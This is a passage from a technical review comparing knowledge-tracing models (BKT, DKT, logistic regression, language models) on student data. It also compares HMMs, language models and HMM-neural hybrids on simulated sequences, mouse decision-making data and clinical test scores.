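Khajah and colleagues proposed four patterns that DKT could use and BKT could not: recent answers matter more than old ones, the order in which a student practises different skills affects learning, some skills are related, and some students are better than others across all skills. They checked the last pattern on Assistments and found a correlation of 0.39 between a student's average score on earlier skills and the score on the next one. They then gave BKT three additions from earlier research.

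**Forgetting** lets a student move from "mastered" back to "not mastered". It mainly makes the model more sensitive to recent answers. Without forgetting, and with the parameters of the worked example, ten right answers in a row raise the belief in mastery so close to 1 that it takes nine errors in a row to bring it below one half. If the student forgets with probability 0.05 at each step, the belief levels off at 0.94 and two errors bring it down to 0.31. The model can also count exercises on other skills as chances to forget. If the student does two such exercises before returning to the skill, the student has three chances to forget it, and the probability of having forgotten is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 per cent.

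**Ability** makes abler students more likely to guess correctly and less likely to slip. The model assumes a range of plausible abilities for each new student and narrows it as answers come in.

**Skill discovery** regroups the exercises. It starts from the experts' grouping and looks for groups in which practice on one exercise improves performance on the others as BKT predicts.

Khajah and colleagues compared the models on Assistments and three other datasets. The Synthetic dataset contains simulated students whose ability drifts over time and whose exercises draw on five hidden skills. Statics comes from a college engineering course with 333 students, and Spanish comes from 182 middle-school students who gave 578,726 answers over a 15-week semester.

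| Dataset | Classic BKT | BKT with all three additions | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistments | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Synthetic | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Statics | slightly below 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Spanish | close to 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.836 |

The most useful addition to BKT differed by dataset. On Assistments, forgetting alone raised the AUC to 0.83. Khajah and colleagues estimate that the scoring method accounts for about 32 per cent of the gap first reported between BKT and DKT, and the lack of forgetting for another 51 per cent. On Synthetic, skill discovery helped most, because the data do not show which exercises test the same skill. On Statics, modelling student ability helped most.

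Khajah and colleagues concluded that DKT's lead came from its flexibility, not from any deep new representation of knowledge. The results support this conclusion for the larger gaps, but the differences of 0.01 on Statics and Spanish come from a single split of the data and could easily be chance.

In another run on Assistments, skill discovery used the labels of individual exercises and reached 0.90, above DKT. The comparison was unfair to DKT, which had seen only skill labels, and Khajah and colleagues say DKT might have done as well with exercise labels. They also reused the 2015 split of the data. Any copied rows would have the same exercise label and fall in the same group, so they may have inflated this score too.

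### Nine datasets and a third competitor

Gervet and colleagues ran a broader test in 2020, with nine datasets and five-fold cross-validation across students. They included logistic regression, which is neither an HMM nor a neural network. It computes a weighted sum of the student's ability, the ease of the question and skill, and the logarithms of the student's counts of past right and wrong answers, both on the skill and overall. It then converts the sum into the probability of a correct answer. Each weight has a plain meaning, but the model has no hidden state.

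For BKT, they used the version with all three additions and left out the classic one.

| Dataset | Students | Logistic regression | DKT | Extended BKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistments 2009 | 3,241 | 0.772 | 0.757 | 0.759 |
| Assistments 2012 | 29,018 | 0.751 | 0.771 | too slow |
| Assistments 2015 | 14,657 | 0.702 | 0.731 | 0.701 |
| Assistments 2017 | 1,708 | 0.714 | 0.770 | 0.710 |
| Algebra 2005 | 574 | 0.831 | 0.821 | too slow |
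| Bridge to Algebra 2006 | 1,146 | 0.803 | 0.790 | too slow |
| Spanish | 182 | 0.863 | 0.832 | 0.851 |
| Statics | 282 | 0.819 | 0.829 | 0.811 |
| Squirrel AI | 24,500 | 0.765 | 0.772 | too slow |

Logistic regression came first on four datasets and DKT on five. Gervet and colleagues are only partly right that Markov methods "lag behind other approaches". Extended BKT beat DKT on two of the five datasets where it finished running. It trailed logistic regression on all five, by at most 0.013. On Assistments 2009, the data behind the original claim, it was level with DKT.

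The amount of data explains part of the pattern. When Gervet and colleagues trained on subsets of the Squirrel AI data of different sizes, logistic regression was more accurate below about a million answers and DKT was more accurate above that. The length of each student's record also mattered. On the Spanish dataset, where a typical student gave almost 3,000 answers, DKT stopped improving after about 1,000 answers from a student, while logistic regression kept improving. DKT improved much faster with new students, however, coming close to its best accuracy on Squirrel AI after ten answers from a student, while logistic regression needed 60.

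DKT's results also depend on whether it predicts one probability for each skill or one for each question. Predicting by question raised its AUC from 0.704 to 0.772 on Squirrel AI and from 0.774 to 0.829 on Statics. With predictions by skill, it would have scored below logistic regression on both datasets. Some of the advantage that people credit to neural networks therefore comes from accounting for differences in question difficulty rather than from memory. Classic BKT treats all questions on a skill as equally hard.

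### Whether the probabilities can be taken at face value

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. But a tutor that stops practice when the predicted probability reaches a fixed threshold needs a calibrated model. If a calibrated model gives a set of answers a 70 per cent chance of being right, about 70 per cent of them are right.

Gervet and colleagues tested whether the probabilities predicted by logistic regression and DKT matched students' actual results, but did not test BKT. Both models looked well calibrated when they grouped answers by predicted probability, but grouping them by how often students got each question right showed large errors on some datasets. On Assistments 2009, both models overestimated students' chances on hard questions and underestimated them on easy ones. On Squirrel AI, both were almost perfectly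 calibrated. Gervet and colleagues conclude that the best models are severely biased on some datasets and that this limits their use in tutoring.

Part of this bias may come from the grouping. In Assistments 2009, half of all questions have answers from ten students or fewer. If ten students answer each question and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, then on about one question in 18, only 30 per cent or fewer will be right by chance. A model that correctly predicts 60 per cent would then seem to overestimate the students on those questions. Squirrel AI has far more students per question, which reduces this effect. Real errors about question difficulty probably remain, and they affect students who meet a hard question even if the model is right on average.

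### Predicting a test outside the tutor

All these comparisons measure how well a model predicts a student's next answer inside the same software. A teacher wants to know what the student can do elsewhere, which is what BKT is meant to estimate. Scruggs, Baker and McLaren (2019), in *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing*, compared the models' estimates with results on a separate written test. They had records from 598 sixth-grade students who worked through 36 or 48 problems on decimal numbers and then took the test, which had 43 questions covering the same four skills.

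DKT does not estimate mastery, so Scruggs and colleagues averaged its predicted probabilities over all the questions a student had attempted on a skill. For BKT, they used the final probability of mastery, and also tried the same kind of average. They also averaged the predictions of an older form of logistic regression that counts past right and wrong answers on each skill. The table gives the correlations between these measures and the test scores.

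| Skill | BKT, final mastery | BKT, averaged | DKT, averaged | Logistic regression, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering decimals | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Placing decimals on a number line | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Completing a sequence | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Adding decimals | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

DKT's estimates were significantly better than BKT's final mastery estimates on the first two skills but not on the others. On ordering decimals, most of the improvement came from averaging, since BKT's averaged predictions reached 0.65. An average reflects how much trouble a student had along the way. The final estimate loses that information, and it barely differs between students when most of them end close to 1. Logistic regression did about as well as DKT, so the task did not require a neural network.

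This result is awkward for the readable model because a tutor shows the probability of mastery on a student's progress bar. Here that probability accounted for 8 to 24 per cent of the variation in test scores, so the state was easy to read but matched the teacher's idea of mastery only loosely. The study covers one topic and only classic BKT, and just four test questions measured the skill of completing a sequence, which limits how high any correlation could be.

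### A faster and richer BKT

Extended BKT was left out of four of the nine comparisons because it was slow to fit, which was partly a software problem. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* (Khajah, 2024) rebuilds BKT in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. PyTorch automatically computes how to adjust the parameters, so a researcher extending the model only has to specify how it makes predictions.

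Khajah used this to give each question its own difficulty and to sort students into 20 types, each with its own adjustments to guessing, slipping, learning and forgetting. For a new student, the model starts with a probability for each type and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every answer. A simpler variant replaces the 20 types with a single scale of ability. Fitting this variant to Assistments 2012, where the 2016 version had been too slow, took 66 seconds for each of the five folds.

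Khajah tested several variants on eight of the nine datasets and compared them with the best scores from 2020. The best variant came within 0.04 of the leading model on seven datasets and was 0.07 behind on the eighth, Assistments 2017. It matched DKT on Bridge to Algebra and beat it on Spanish.

An AUC difference of 0.04 is not negligible, given that DKT never led logistic regression by more than 0.03 in the 2020 study, except on Assistments 2017. The leading models in this comparison were also four years old by then. But Khajah had not tuned the training settings of the new models, and tuning might have made them more accurate.

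The added parts also make the model harder to read. Khajah examined the fit for Bridge to Algebra and found that, for about 27 per cent of the skills, the skill parameters alone implied that mastery made no difference to the answer. These skills lay exactly on the boundary of a constraint that prevented the reversed-state fault, in which mastery makes right answers less likely. Khajah argues that the actual chance of a right answer depends on the skill, the question and the student together. That is correct, but it means a teacher can no longer judge a skill from its guess and slip values alone, as they could in classic BKT.

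### Language models as student models

Many new tutoring programs use large language models, and some developers expect these models to take over tracking what a student knows. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, tested this with Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They gave it each student's history as text, with question numbers, skill names and results, and took the probability it assigned to a correct next answer as its prediction. The data were 450,146 Assistments answers.

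| Model | AUC | Training time on student data | Updates in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.83 | 51 seconds | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B as released | 0.69 | none | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 198 hours | 45% |

The fine-tuning also ran on far more powerful hardware than DKT's training.

The last column shows how often the estimate for a skill fell after a right answer or rose after a wrong one. Hooshyar and colleagues describe DKT's updates as stable and correct in direction, but its 41 per cent is close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. This cannot happen in classic BKT if guess and slip add up to less than 1 and initial mastery is above the level that the belief approaches after an endless run of wrong answers. In DKT, though, such a move need not be an error. A student may fail several decimals questions between two fractions questions, and DKT can lower its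 estimate for fractions as a result.

In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026), the language models also received the text of the questions. The researchers, most of whom work for the learning platform Eedi, tested most of the models on 1,600 students, with 40 predictions per student. DKT was right 71.8 per cent of the time. Among language models not trained on student data, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best, at 66.5 per cent, though rate limits restricted its test to 200 students. Always predicting that the student would answer correctly would have scored the same on all 1,600. GPT-4o mini reached only 58.6 per cent.

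A one-billion-parameter Llama model reached 71.0 per cent after fine-tuning on student answers, almost level with DKT. This suggests that the other language models mainly lacked training on such answers. The language models' higher cost is harder to fix. Bhattacharyya and colleagues estimate that making 40 predictions for each of 100,000 students would cost less than $2 a year with DKT and between $1,230 and $24,741 with the language models.

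Both studies used small or inexpensive language models, so they are poor evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Neither included BKT. A language model's main advantage is that it can use the text of a question nobody has answered yet, for which DKT and BKT have at most a skill label. The studies barely tested this advantage, because Hooshyar and colleagues withheld the question text and Bhattacharyya and colleagues used test questions that were already in the specialized models' training data. In *Next Token Knowledge Tracing*, Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025) fine-tune language models on student histories that include the wording of each question, and report that the wording improves predictions.

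### What it took to close the gap

BKT matched DKT's accuracy in the cases where researchers identified what it lacked. Khajah and colleagues acknowledge that this took a lot of effort, because they had to understand the subject, analyse the model's limitations and find a separate remedy for each one. DKT's creators used a general-purpose network, so they did not have to decide in advance whether students forget or which skills are related, but they then had more difficulty working out what the network had learned.

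Classic BKT takes little computation to fit, but the version with all three additions needed a sampling method that took days on large datasets, whereas logistic regression and DKT took under two minutes. Khajah's 2024 version removed most of this computation for the model with question difficulty and a single scale of ability. Skill discovery remained slow, at 51 minutes per fold on Assistments 2012.

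Skill discovery can also make BKT's results hard to interpret, which defeats the purpose of choosing it. Scruggs and colleagues point out that BKT then reports mastery of skills defined by a program rather than those on the teacher's list. In Khajah's work on a set of equation-solving exercises, the program matched the accuracy of the experts' 114 skills with only 15 of its own, but Khajah struggled to say what the new skills were until the paper's reviewers suggested descriptions, such as moving all the terms with the variable to one side of the equation. For two of the four most common skills, the fitted probability of learning was 0.004 per exercise, so practice hardly helped.

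One can also start from the network and make part of it readable. In *RegKT*, Girard, Pinto and colleagues (2025) train DKT so that its internal vector also yields an ability score close to the one from a standard test-scoring model. On part of the 2009 Assistments data, this raised the AUC from 0.741 to 0.772. The addition requires little analysis of the subject, but it gives a teacher one overall score per student rather than a list of mastered skills.

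The largest remaining gap is on Assistments 2017, which records every attempt at a question, while the other datasets keep only the first. When Gervet and colleagues restricted it to first attempts, DKT's lead over logistic regression fell from 0.056 to 0.016. They also trained a separate DKT for each skill on the full data. These models had no information about other skills but still beat logistic regression by 0.030, so DKT's advantage must come partly from the exact order of a student's answers on one skill. Gervet and colleagues wonder whether DKT detects habits such as gaming the software for answers, but they could not identify the pattern, so nobody can yet add it to BKT as a named parameter.

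## Predicting simulated sequences and animal choices: HMMs against language models

Nobody knows exactly what process produces students' answers, so a neural network may beat BKT only because BKT's assumptions are wrong. Sequences simulated from an HMM avoid this problem because the model's assumptions hold exactly. No predictor that has only the observations can then do better on average than the HMM with its true parameters. In practice, researchers have to estimate those parameters, and an HMM with estimated parameters can predict less accurately than another model even on data that an HMM generated.

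### Language models that receive only the sequence

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. In 2025, Dai and colleagues tested whether it works for HMM data. They built 234 HMMs with 2 to 64 hidden states and drew 4,096 sequences of 2,048 observations from each. They wrote the observations as letters and had open Qwen and Llama models predict the next letter after seeing between 4 and 2,048 letters.

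The competing methods, which had to learn from the same single sequence, were the Baum–Welch algorithm with the correct number of states, the spectral method, tables of short letter sequences (n-grams), an LSTM and a two-layer transformer. The language models generally predicted better than all of them. In a typical case, with eight states and eight possible observations, the spectral method was unstable until it had about 512 observations. The best n-gram table used only the latest letter. Baum–Welch improved slowly, and in several settings its accuracy fell for a while as the sequence grew longer.

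The LSTM and the transformer were tiny, and Dai and colleagues trained them from scratch on one sequence at a time, with only 16 sequences per setting. The two models' poor results are therefore weak evidence about how neural networks perform with more training data. The language models had already been trained on huge amounts of text, though not for this task.

### How entropy and mixing affect accuracy

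The number of hidden states mattered less than how random each step was. Transition entropy is the average uncertainty about the next state given the current one, and emission entropy is the uncertainty about the observation given the state. With 16 states, transition entropy is at most 4 bits.

At low entropy, the language models came close to the accuracy of a predictor that used the true parameters. With 16 states and a transition entropy of 3.5 bits, a gap remained even after 2,048 observations. But there was little to gain in such cases, because at the highest entropies even the predictor with the true parameters barely beat random guessing. When Dai and colleagues held entropy at the same fraction of its maximum, the language model approached its final accuracy equally fast with 4, 8 and 16 states, although that accuracy was lower with more states.

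Learning also took longer when the influence of past states faded slowly (slow mixing), as the spectral bound suggests. In an HMM with two equally common states, the process changes state about 500 times in 2,048 observations if the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix is 0.5, but only about ten times if it is 0.99, which is too few for any method to learn much about the transition probabilities.

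Dai and colleagues suggest that scientists could use these patterns to diagnose their own data. If a language model's accuracy rises steadily as it receives more of a sequence, the sequence has learnable structure. If accuracy stays low, the process may be very random or slow to mix. However, a rising curve does not show that the structure is an HMM, and the rat data below cast doubt on the suggested explanations for low accuracy.

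### The most likely path is not the best predictor

The predictor with the true parameters, which Dai and colleagues describe as the theoretical optimum, is not quite optimal. It takes the last state on the most likely path found by the Viterbi algorithm and predicts the next observation as if the process were certainly in that state. The best possible forecast comes from the forward algorithm, which weights each state's forecast by its probability in the belief state.

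In the BKT example, forecasting from the most likely path reverses the prediction. After a wrong answer and then a right one, the probability of mastery is 0.55, but the most likely path ends in "not mastered". The forward algorithm gives a 0.63 probability that the next answer is right. The most likely path gives 0.305, so it predicts a wrong answer and will be mistaken for 63 per cent of such students.

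A language model that matches the Viterbi-based accuracy may therefore still fall short of the optimum. The comparison also disadvantaged Baum–Welch. Dai and colleagues used its fitted parameters to predict in a similar way to the Viterbi method, so even a perfect fit would have lost some accuracy. The loss is small when the observations make the current state nearly certain, and larger when they are noisy.

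### Baum–Welch in the 2026 follow-up

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (July 2026) used the forward algorithm to compute both the optimal predictions and Baum–Welch's predictions. They tested 12 open language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 75 four-state HMMs, which covered five levels of transition entropy, five levels of emission entropy and three different numbers of possible observations.

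The language models again approached the optimum as the sequence grew longer, with some exceptions. This time Baum–Welch performed strongly on short sequences.

| | 2025 experiments | 2026 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| HMM settings | 234 | 75 |
| Hidden states | 2 to 64 | 4 |
| Longest sequence | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Optimum, using the true parameters | Most likely path | Forward algorithm |
| Baum–Welch's predictions | Similar to the most likely path | Forward algorithm |
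| Baum–Welch's performance | Slow and often unreliable | Strong on short sequences |

The two results are compatible. The better prediction rule and the smaller models should both have helped Baum–Welch. An HMM with four states and four possible observations has 27 free parameters, while one with eight of each has 119. With 64 states, the transition matrix alone has 4,032 free probabilities, almost twice the number of observations in a 2025 sequence. The researchers also told Baum–Welch how many states there were, information the language models lacked and that is most valuable when there are few observations.

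Two weaknesses of Baum–Welch help explain how a language model could still predict better. It can stop at a local optimum, and the 2025 results are averages over random starts instead of the best of them. It also produces a single set of parameters, which may fit chance patterns when data are scarce. A language model predicts without choosing HMM parameters. Some researchers interpret in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference, which would weigh many possible explanations instead of relying on one.

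The maximum likelihood estimator for an HMM is consistent, so its forecasts should approach the optimum as the sequence grows. If a model fitted by Baum–Welch to a long sequence from a small, well-mixing HMM predicts badly, the cause is probably the search or the prediction rule rather than the HMM's assumptions.

The follow-up also reports that language models can fall short of the optimum. In one setting with slow mixing and noisy observations, the best forecast has to combine evidence from a long stretch of the past, but the language model performed about as well as a simple weighted combination of recent observations. Dai and colleagues conclude, partly from probes of the models' internal activations, that language models rely on such approximations even where a longer memory would predict better.

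### Transformers trained on HMM data

Earlier experiments suggested that transformers learn HMMs poorly. Hu, Liu and Jin (2024), in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, trained transformers and recurrent networks from scratch on five million 120-step sequences generated by each HMM. The recurrent networks learned faster and made smaller errors on every type of HMM tested, and they were less sensitive to training settings.

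The number of layers a transformer needed depended on how long old observations stayed relevant. For HMMs with random transition and emission probabilities, which mix fast, the same small number of layers was enough for any sequence length. In other HMMs, old observations never stop being relevant. In one of these, each possible observation has its own cyclic order of the states and moves the process one step along it. Finding the present state requires applying all the moves in order.

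A recurrent network can apply each move as it arrives, just as the forward algorithm updates the belief state. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but it can combine neighbouring moves into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. Hu and colleagues prove that a transformer with L layers can represent an HMM over at least 2^L steps, so seven layers are enough for 120 steps. In their experiments, the depth needed grew roughly with the logarithm of the sequence length.

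The hardest HMM also revealed its state only occasionally, and most of its observations gave the networks almost nothing to learn from. The recurrent networks learned to predict it, but the transformers failed at every depth tried. Hu and colleagues reduced transformers' errors on some tasks by feeding their output back as input every few steps during training, which makes them partly recurrent but slows training.

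The networks of Hu and colleagues learned one HMM from millions of sequences, whereas in the language model experiments the model has to work out an unfamiliar HMM from a single sequence in its prompt. Not every HMM is difficult for a transformer. In the 2026 follow-up, Dai and colleagues trained transformers on an HMM with three states and found that a single layer with one attention operation was enough. That layer placed nearly all its attention weight on a few recent observations.

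### An HMM of mouse strategies

With real animals, nobody knows the true states, and a scientist often wants to discover them. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, studied 37 mice in an International Brain Laboratory experiment. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, at a contrast ranging from invisible to full. The mouse turned a wheel to indicate the side, and received water for a correct choice or a burst of noise and a short delay for a wrong one.

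Trained mice make mistakes even when the pattern is easy to see. The classic explanation is that a mouse ignores the pattern on some fraction of trials, at random and independently of the trials before. Ashwood and colleagues used an HMM to test whether these lapses instead come in runs. Each hidden state has its own logistic regression, which gives the probability of choosing right as

P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−w·x))

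Here x contains the contrast (negative for a pattern on the left), a constant, the mouse's previous choice and the side of the previous pattern. The weights w differ between states. The constant's weight captures a preference for one side, and the last two weights capture habits such as repeating a rewarded choice. The classic explanation is a special case with two states, in which the chance of a lapse does not depend on the current state.

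A model with three states predicted better than the classic one for all 37 mice. In one state, which Ashwood and colleagues call "engaged", the mouse's choice depended mostly on the pattern. In the other two, it strongly favoured left or right. One mouse was correct on 90 per cent of trials when engaged and on about 60 per cent in each biased state. The typical mouse was engaged 69 per cent of the time. The median expected stay was 24 trials in the engaged state and 12 or 13 in the biased ones, far longer than the 1.25 trials the classic model implies for a mouse that lapses on a fifth of its trials.

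These states have better support than many others that researchers have named:

- **Response times.** The fit did not use them, yet they differed between engaged and biased trials in every mouse, and the slowest responses came mostly from the biased states.
- **Gradual change.** A rival model in which the weights drift slowly from trial to trial predicted held-out choices less well for all 37 mice.
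- **Recovery.** Ashwood and colleagues simulated choices from known parameters and found that their procedure recovered them from about as many trials as they had for each mouse.

*Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports that mice in two other tasks, one with sounds and one with images, also switch between several performance states, and links these states to how aroused the animals are and how they move.

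The number of states is partly a matter of judgment. Models with four or five states predicted slightly better than the three-state model, but the fourth state mainly split "engaged" into two versions with slightly different side preferences. Ashwood and colleagues kept three states because they were simpler to interpret. They chose four for a second task, in which 15 mice judged how fast a light flashed. The extra state described mice that tended to repeat a rewarded choice.

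### Whether 86.2 per cent beats 82.2 per cent

The three-state HMM predicted 82.2 per cent of the mice's choices, compared with 79.4 per cent for the classic model and 78 per cent for a single logistic regression. Dai and colleagues gave a language model the sequence of patterns, choices and rewards for each of seven mice. With more than 1,000 trials in its prompt, the language model predicted 86.2 per cent of the choices. They conclude that it outperformed the HMM built by experts, but the 82.2 and 86.2 per cent figures come from different tests.

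| | HMM | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | 37 | 7 |
| Trials | First 90 of each session | In order, with no stated limit per session |
| Data from each mouse | At least 3,000 trials | More than 1,000 trials in the prompt |
| Trials used to infer the mouse's condition | Earlier and later ones | Earlier ones only |
| Choices predicted | 82.2% | 86.2% |

The choice of trials could account for much of the difference. In the first 90 trials of a session, the pattern is equally likely to appear on either side. After that, it appears on one side 80 per cent of the time, in blocks of 20 to 100 trials. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* found that mice tend to use left-biased strategies in blocks that favour the left and right-biased strategies in blocks that favour the right, so choices in these blocks should be easier to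 predict. Dai and colleagues say they followed the descriptions in the earlier paper, but they do not say whether they left these blocks out.

Using seven unusually good mice could also raise any model's score. If a mouse is correct on 86 per cent of trials, the rule "it will choose the side with the pattern" predicts 86 per cent of its choices without any knowledge of its strategy. When Dai and colleagues removed the patterns from the prompt and left only choices and rewards, the language model's accuracy fell to about chance, so it depended heavily on knowing where the pattern was.

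One difference between the tests favoured the HMM. Ashwood and colleagues held out a fifth of the trials and used smoothing, which inferred the mouse's state on each from both earlier and later trials in the session. The language model had to predict each choice from the past alone.

Both models had the patterns, choices and rewards, but they also used this information differently. The HMM received only the previous trial directly, so older trials could affect its prediction only through the state. It also assumed that the effect of a pattern grows in proportion to its contrast, so that full contrast counts 16 times as much as a contrast of 6.25 per cent. Neither a language model nor an HMM has to make that assumption. An HMM could give each contrast its own weight, as the regression in *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* does. This would add a few parameters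 to each state and leave "engaged" as easy to recognize as before.

The four-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using readable states. A fair test would score both models on the same trials of the same mice, using only earlier trials to predict each choice, and would include the simple rule as a baseline. It should also score the predicted probabilities, because accuracy depends only on which side a model rates as more likely. It gives a model no credit for correctly predicting that a biased mouse is less certain to follow the pattern than an engaged one.

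### Rats that learn from rewards

Dai and colleagues found the opposite for rats in a harder task. Each side gave a reward with a probability that drifted over time, and with no pattern to indicate the currently better side, the rat had to work it out from past rewards.

More context barely improved the language model's accuracy, which remained far below that of a specialized model. Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues had found the specialized model by generating programs automatically and keeping the versions that fitted the data best. The search took a great deal of computation, but it produced a short program that a scientist can read and interpret.

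Dai and colleagues point out that the flat curve resembles those for HMMs with high entropy and slow mixing, and suggest that the rats' behaviour is complex. But the program predicted the choices better, so they contained structure that the language model missed. Someone with only the language model's curve might have concluded that the rats were close to unpredictable. The result shows that a readable model can beat a language model, but the comparison did not include an HMM, so whether one would have done so is unknown.

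### What the scientist loses with the language model

Even if the language model still predicts the mice's choices better in a fair test, that would not answer Ashwood and colleagues' question. Their HMM gives the probability of leaving the engaged state and the weight of the pattern in each state. It also assigns every trial to a likely strategy, so neuroscientists can compare brain activity on engaged and biased trials. Dai and colleagues concede that extracting transition and emission probabilities from a language model is "nontrivial", and that scientists often need this kind of interpretability.

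The language model is still useful to people who build HMMs, because it takes little effort to run and can show when a fitted HMM has missed something. If it predicted the same trials clearly better than the three-state HMM, the scientist would next look for the trials where the two disagree. If those trials all followed two errors in a row, for instance, the scientist could add recent errors as an input and refit the HMM.

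## Models that combine an HMM with a neural network

Someone who wants both named states and better forecasts can combine an HMM and a neural network in one model. How much of a forecast the states explain depends on how the two parts are connected. If the data can affect the forecast only through the states, a reader who understands the states can follow the forecast. If the network can also pass information from the data to the forecast without going through the states, the states may explain very little of the forecast.

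### An LSTM that corrects an HMM

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, tested three combinations, mostly on predicting text one character at a time. In one, they trained an LSTM and then fitted a 20-state HMM to its internal vectors to summarize how those vectors changed. On a million characters of Shakespeare, this HMM predicted the next character slightly worse than an ordinary ten-state HMM trained directly on the text.

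In the other two, the HMM and a small LSTM process the text side by side, and a final layer adds up their contributions:

score of a character = sum of (belief in each state × that state's weight for the character) + sum of (each LSTM number × its weight for the character) + a constant

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The HMM's contribution stays readable because each state has one weight per character, but the LSTM's does not. The researchers either trained the HMM first and then trained the LSTM to fill the gaps in the HMM's predictions, or trained both together, which took about ten times as long.

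The table gives the average log-probability of the correct next character for hybrids with ten HMM states (higher is better). The Linux data are five million characters of source code. The HMM alone scored −2.76 on Linux and −2.69 on Shakespeare.

| LSTM size | Linux: LSTM alone | Linux: HMM first | Linux: joint | Shakespeare: LSTM alone | Shakespeare: HMM first | Shakespeare: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
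| 5 | −2.54 | −2.33 | −2.37 | −2.41 | −2.30 | −2.21 |
| 10 | −2.17 | −2.14 | −2.19 | −2.23 | −2.19 | −2.12 |
| 15 | −2.03 | −1.96 | −2.00 | −2.10 | −2.13 | −2.03 |
| 20 | −1.88 | −1.87 | −1.91 | −2.03 | −2.05 | −1.97 |

The HMM helped the smallest LSTM considerably but barely helped the largest. On the Shakespeare text, training the HMM first made the two larger LSTMs slightly worse, though joint training still helped them. These results are now mainly of historical interest. The LSTMs had at most 20 dimensions, while the DKT networks of the same period had 200 units. The trend suggests that the HMM would have added even less to a network of that size.

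The HMM states were partly readable. On the Linux data, one state corresponded to comments and indentation, another to the remaining spaces, and a third to punctuation and brackets. The LSTM's ten dimensions mostly tracked comments, and several did so at once.

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez also predicted heartbeats from six physiological signals. When they trained on 15 patients and tested on five others, the HMM, the LSTM and the hybrid all scored −0.54 on the continuous signals. Adding a network to the ten-state HMM made the model harder to read without improving its score.

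### An HMM written as a recurrent network

An HMM's forward algorithm is already a recurrence, so a recurrent network can reproduce it exactly. Baucum, Khojandi and Papamarkou (2020), in *Hidden Markov models as recurrent neural networks*, built such a network, the hidden Markov recurrent neural network (HMRNN). Its weights are the HMM's initial, transition and emission probabilities. For each state j and each possible observation o, it has a unit that computes

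max(0, b(o | j) × h(j) + y(o) − 1)

where h(j) is the forward value of state j before the new observation, and y(o) is 1 if o occurred and 0 otherwise. If o occurred, the 1s cancel and the unit outputs b(o | j) × h(j), as the forward algorithm requires. If it did not, the expression is negative or zero, so the unit outputs 0.

The student from the earlier examples has an initial mastery of 0.4 and gets the first question wrong. For "mastered", the unit for a wrong answer outputs 0.1 × 0.4 + 1 − 1 = 0.04, and the unit for a right answer outputs 0 because 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 is negative. For "not mastered", the outputs are 0.48 and 0. The nonzero outputs, 0.04 and 0.48, are the forward values from the first section. The network then multiplies them by the transition matrix and repeats the step for the next answer. At the end, it adds up the forward values and takes the negative logarithm, so its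 training error is exactly the HMM's negative log-likelihood.

Gradient descent replaces Baum–Welch as the fitting procedure. In 27 simulated settings with 5, 10 or 20 states, Baucum and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the two methods recovered the true parameters. Both methods estimated that a state produced its matching observation about 80 per cent of the time, whether the true figure was 60, 75 or 90 per cent.

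The network form lets researchers attach other networks and train them together with the HMM, much as Khajah later did with BKT in PyTorch. Baucum and colleagues did this with data from 426 people with mild cognitive impairment, who took the MMSE, a short test of mental function, at three to five yearly visits. The three hidden states stand for no, borderline and mild impairment, and the observations are the matching ranges of test scores. One added network sets each patient's initial state probabilities from sex, age, shrinkage of the temporal lobe and a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. Another uses the probability of the most impaired state to predict a separate dementia rating.

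The researchers then predicted each patient's last score range from the first. The average probability given to the correct range, weighted so that common ranges did not dominate, was 0.413 for the combined model and 0.371 for the plain HMM. The difference is statistically significant, but assigning equal probability to the three ranges would score 0.333, so neither model forecasts well.

The additions also changed what a clinician would conclude from the parameters.

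| | Plain HMM | Extended HMRNN |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline patient scores in the borderline range | 82% | 55% |
| Borderline patient scores in the normal range | 18% | 45% |
| Mildly impaired patient scores in the matching range | 84% | 69% |
| Unimpaired patient is still unimpaired a year later | 90% | 97% |

Under the plain HMM, a person without impairment stays in that state for about ten years on average. Under the extended model, the average is 33 years, and many changes in score are testing error rather than real decline. Baucum and colleagues suggest that the MMSE might be more useful with fewer categories, and cite earlier research that also suggests this. The extended model uses more evidence about each patient, but this interpretation of the scores depends mainly on emission probabilities, which both procedures estimated poorly in the simulations.

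Every part of this hybrid is readable. Each added network has a single layer, so it is an ordinary logistic regression whose weights a clinician can inspect. The patient's age and brain scan affect the forecast only through the initial state probabilities.

### Networks that set the probabilities

A network can also generate the HMM's tables. In DenseHMM, which Sicking, Pintz and colleagues (2022), in *DenseHMM*, propose, every state i has learned vectors uᵢ and zᵢ, and the transition probabilities come from their dot products:

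a(i, j) = exp(uⱼ · zᵢ) ÷ [exp(u₁ · zᵢ) + … + exp(u_K · zᵢ)]

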